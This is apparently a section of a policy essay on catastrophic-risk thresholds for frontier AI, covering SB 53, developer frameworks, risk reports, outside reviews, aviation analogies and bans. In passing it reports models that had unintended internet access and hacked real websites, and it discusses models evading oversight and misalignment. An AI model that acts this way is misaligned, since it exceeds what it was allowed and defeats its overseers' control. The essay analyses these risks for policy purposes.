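Developers wrote safety frameworks before governments required them, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU's rules and for California's SB 53. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

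This definition specifies the size of the harm fairly precisely but not its probability. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 50 deaths is "material". The harm is also far smaller than the catastrophes in most of the expert surveys. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, by comparison, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An estimate made for one of these definitions can't be reused for the other without the large adjustments that the surveys showed.

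California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it doesn't approve models before release. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a framework, which gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments, since vague ones are harder to break.

### What the developers publish

The leading developers state their main conclusions in several forms, and none of the conclusions in the table is a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's come from its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*.

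| Developer | Form of the conclusion | Operative phrase | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Verbal level | Risk is "low" | Tests, experience with earlier models, monitoring |
| OpenAI | Capability threshold, then a judgement about safeguards | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Capability tests and expert assessments |
| Google DeepMind | Capability threshold | "Critical Capability Levels" | Capability tests and, for scheming, a safety case |
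| xAI (August 2025) | Test score | "less than 1 out of 20" | Share of restricted requests that the model answers |

The only number in the table is xAI's, which measures how often a model answers questions it should refuse, not how often those answers would lead to an attack.

When OpenAI introduced its two current capability thresholds, it said that a model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create "unprecedented new pathways" to it. In August 2026, the company reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In another statement, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. A company that acts on that basis needs much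 less evidence than one that waits until it has confirmed the danger.

Anthropic also started with capability thresholds. Its first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the policy that month and introduced regular risk reports, which it said "quantify risk".

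### How low is "low"?

The August report covers three dangers: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down by whether the misalignment is already known and how widely it occurs. It treats the risk in each category as the product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This decomposition belongs in Stage 2, but Anthropic describes most of the factors in words instead of numbers. For example, it considers unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

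Readers who put numbers on those words can get very different answers. Suppose such misalignment would lead to catastrophe 1% to 10% of the time if nobody stopped it, and safeguards would stop 50% to 70% of those cases.

| Meaning of "very unlikely" | Resulting probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% to 10%, as on EFSA's standard scale | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 20,000 |

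With the break-even point of 1 in 10,000 from the release example, a developer would delay under the first reading and release under the second. Anthropic presumably means something closer to the second, but the wording allows either.

Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the individual claims would have supported "very low", and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less sure of them. He agrees with that choice. Anthropic's adjustment resembles the correction by Ord and colleagues for the chance that an argument is wrong, but Anthropic did not put a number on that chance.

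Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. If that is true, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice problems as reliably as it assumes. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only after OpenAI's incident prompted a review.

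The rating for chemical and biological weapons changed because of a more ordinary failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons didn't run on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that this affected about 133 million exchanges and a pool of around 50,000 contractors. One internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so the failure couldn't show up in the logs.

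Anthropic used another model to search the old exchanges, which flagged 1,197. Most came from the company's own staff or from deliberate testing. People read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. Even so, Anthropic sensibly raised its rating from "very low" to "low but not negligible", because the discovery made other unknown failures seem more likely. The February rating was based on the assumption that the filters were working, and a fault tree that treated blocking and logging as independent would have had the same flaw.

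### Who checks the estimate?

In each of these cases, the company that wants to use the model also estimates its risk. Outside reviewers can help, but their access varies. METR (2026) had some non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim, though the risk could still be very low.

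METR's later review of the August report's misalignment section was "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. A veto still makes outside reviews less valuable, because the public might never see an unfavourable one.

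Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review the misalignment section, with access to many internal messages and documents. According to Clubic, the 24-minute review called the section an honest account of what the company believed, but described one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified. The model's approval is weak evidence because it was one of the systems whose risk the section assessed. Its criticism is more useful because people can check it against the documents.

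It might be better for one outside team to assess several companies with the same method, because that makes it easier to see whether one company's "low" risk is lower than another's. METR tried this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

### Numerical limits in other industries

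Nuclear and aviation regulators use numerical risk targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for reactors is a core-damage rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe to have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The aviation figure came from a base rate. Serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours when regulators developed the rule, and around a tenth of them resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems. This gave a target of 1 in 10 million for all such failures together. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them.

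Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to confirm such a low rate. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of parts. As with reactors, this works only if they allow for failures with a shared cause.

The method can also fail when an assumption about people is wrong. Boeing didn't classify a false activation of the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Two crashes that followed false activations, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Reactors have a similar problem. Raju counted one damaged core per 1,900 reactor-years worldwide, about five times the NRC's benchmark rate.

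An AI regulator could copy the aviation approach by starting with a total risk and dividing it up. Suppose a government accepted a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe from all frontier AI. With 20 models, and the eight pathways to harm that Anthropic considers for misalignment, each pathway in each model would get an equal share of 1 in 1.6 million. But the government would have no base rate for setting the total, and no list of pathways it could trust to be complete. Each share would also shrink whenever someone released another model.

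### Can a very uncertain estimate enforce a limit?

Suppose the law set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a new model, and assessors gave a 90% range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The next table assumes that their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution.

| Figure that the law compares with the limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 1 in 10 million | Pass |
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | Pass |
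| Mean | About 1 in 2,000 | Fail |
| High end of the range | 1 in 1,000 | Fail |

The model's median risk estimate is a tenth of the limit, but its mean is five times the limit. A law that specified only the limit would let the developer choose the more favorable figure. If the range extended only tenfold on either side of the same median, the mean would be about 1 in 38,000, which is also within the limit, and the high end would only just reach it. Estimates for loss of control usually have much wider ranges.

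A limit can still work when the whole range is on one side of it. When the range spans the limit, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the same estimate, the model in the table can't go on sale if the developer has to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but the regulator can't stop the sale if it has to show that the risk is above that limit. Legislators may therefore have more influence by assigning the burden of proof than by choosing between limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

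The burden of proof matters even more when the estimate comes from a scenario model, because such a model gives a lower bound on the risk, which can help a regulator show a breach but can't help a developer show compliance.

### Risk, capability or an outright ban?

Supporters of risk thresholds argue that risk is what people care about, and that a threshold based on it gives credit for good defences, as in the phishing example. Such a threshold also lets a government compare AI with other dangers. The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough, and that a company under pressure to release a product will be tempted to choose favourable assumptions.

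Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds and can give earlier warning. But the person who sets one has already made a judgement about risk, often without writing it down. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that developers use a risk threshold to set the capability threshold, then rely mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions.

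Righetti's model of biological attacks could be used to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. Suppose a government decides that an AI model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic. If AI helps only science and engineering graduates, and nothing else changes, each percentage point of uplift in the laboratory adds about 0.03 points to that probability. The capability threshold would then be an uplift of about three points. To have a good chance of detecting a rise of that size, from 1% to about 4%, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Active Site had.

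The threshold still depends on how many people want to start an epidemic. If ten times as many people wanted to, the threshold would fall to about 0.3 points, and if a tenth as many did, it would rise to 32. Converting a risk threshold into a capability threshold leaves this uncertainty in place, but it lets experts debate it once, before a company has a finished AI model that it wants to sell. That seems a good reason to prefer the combined approach for misuse, but it is less convincing for loss of control, where nobody has a comparable risk model for the conversion.

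Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz thinks the new version gives too little weight to other routes to such weapons. He expects a company whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless to change the threshold or find a way around it. A threshold is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it at any time, although some revisions are improvements because early thresholds were often vague.

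Competition also puts pressure on thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. At a July 2026 meeting of the Code's taskforce, the AI Office told developers to use such "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards (CADE Project, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

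The reasoning behind these clauses is that one more dangerous model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. This can be true for each company and still lead to a bad result. If ten companies each add a 1 in 10,000 risk, the last is responsible for only a tenth of the total, but the total is about 1 in 1,000.

Outright limits avoid this argument because they apply regardless of the estimate. The EU already uses some for other harms. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A company can't defend such a system by showing that the expected harm is small. Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which began in September 2025, want governments to agree on similar bans for the most dangerous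 uses and behaviours of AI. They have suggested banning AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

Bans work best when inspectors can recognise a violation. It is fairly clear whether a country has given an AI system authority over nuclear weapons, but much less clear when a model has become a "superintelligence". A ban based on computing power instead could prohibit harmless models and miss dangerous ones that need little computing power. Critics also point out that a ban could do harm, for example by preventing medical research, and that ignoring this harm requires some confidence that the danger is large.

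Bans only postpone the need for estimates. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Developers would then have to persuade doubtful scientists before building the system. They would probably need to address the same disagreements that still divided the concerned and skeptical forecasters after eight weeks of discussion.
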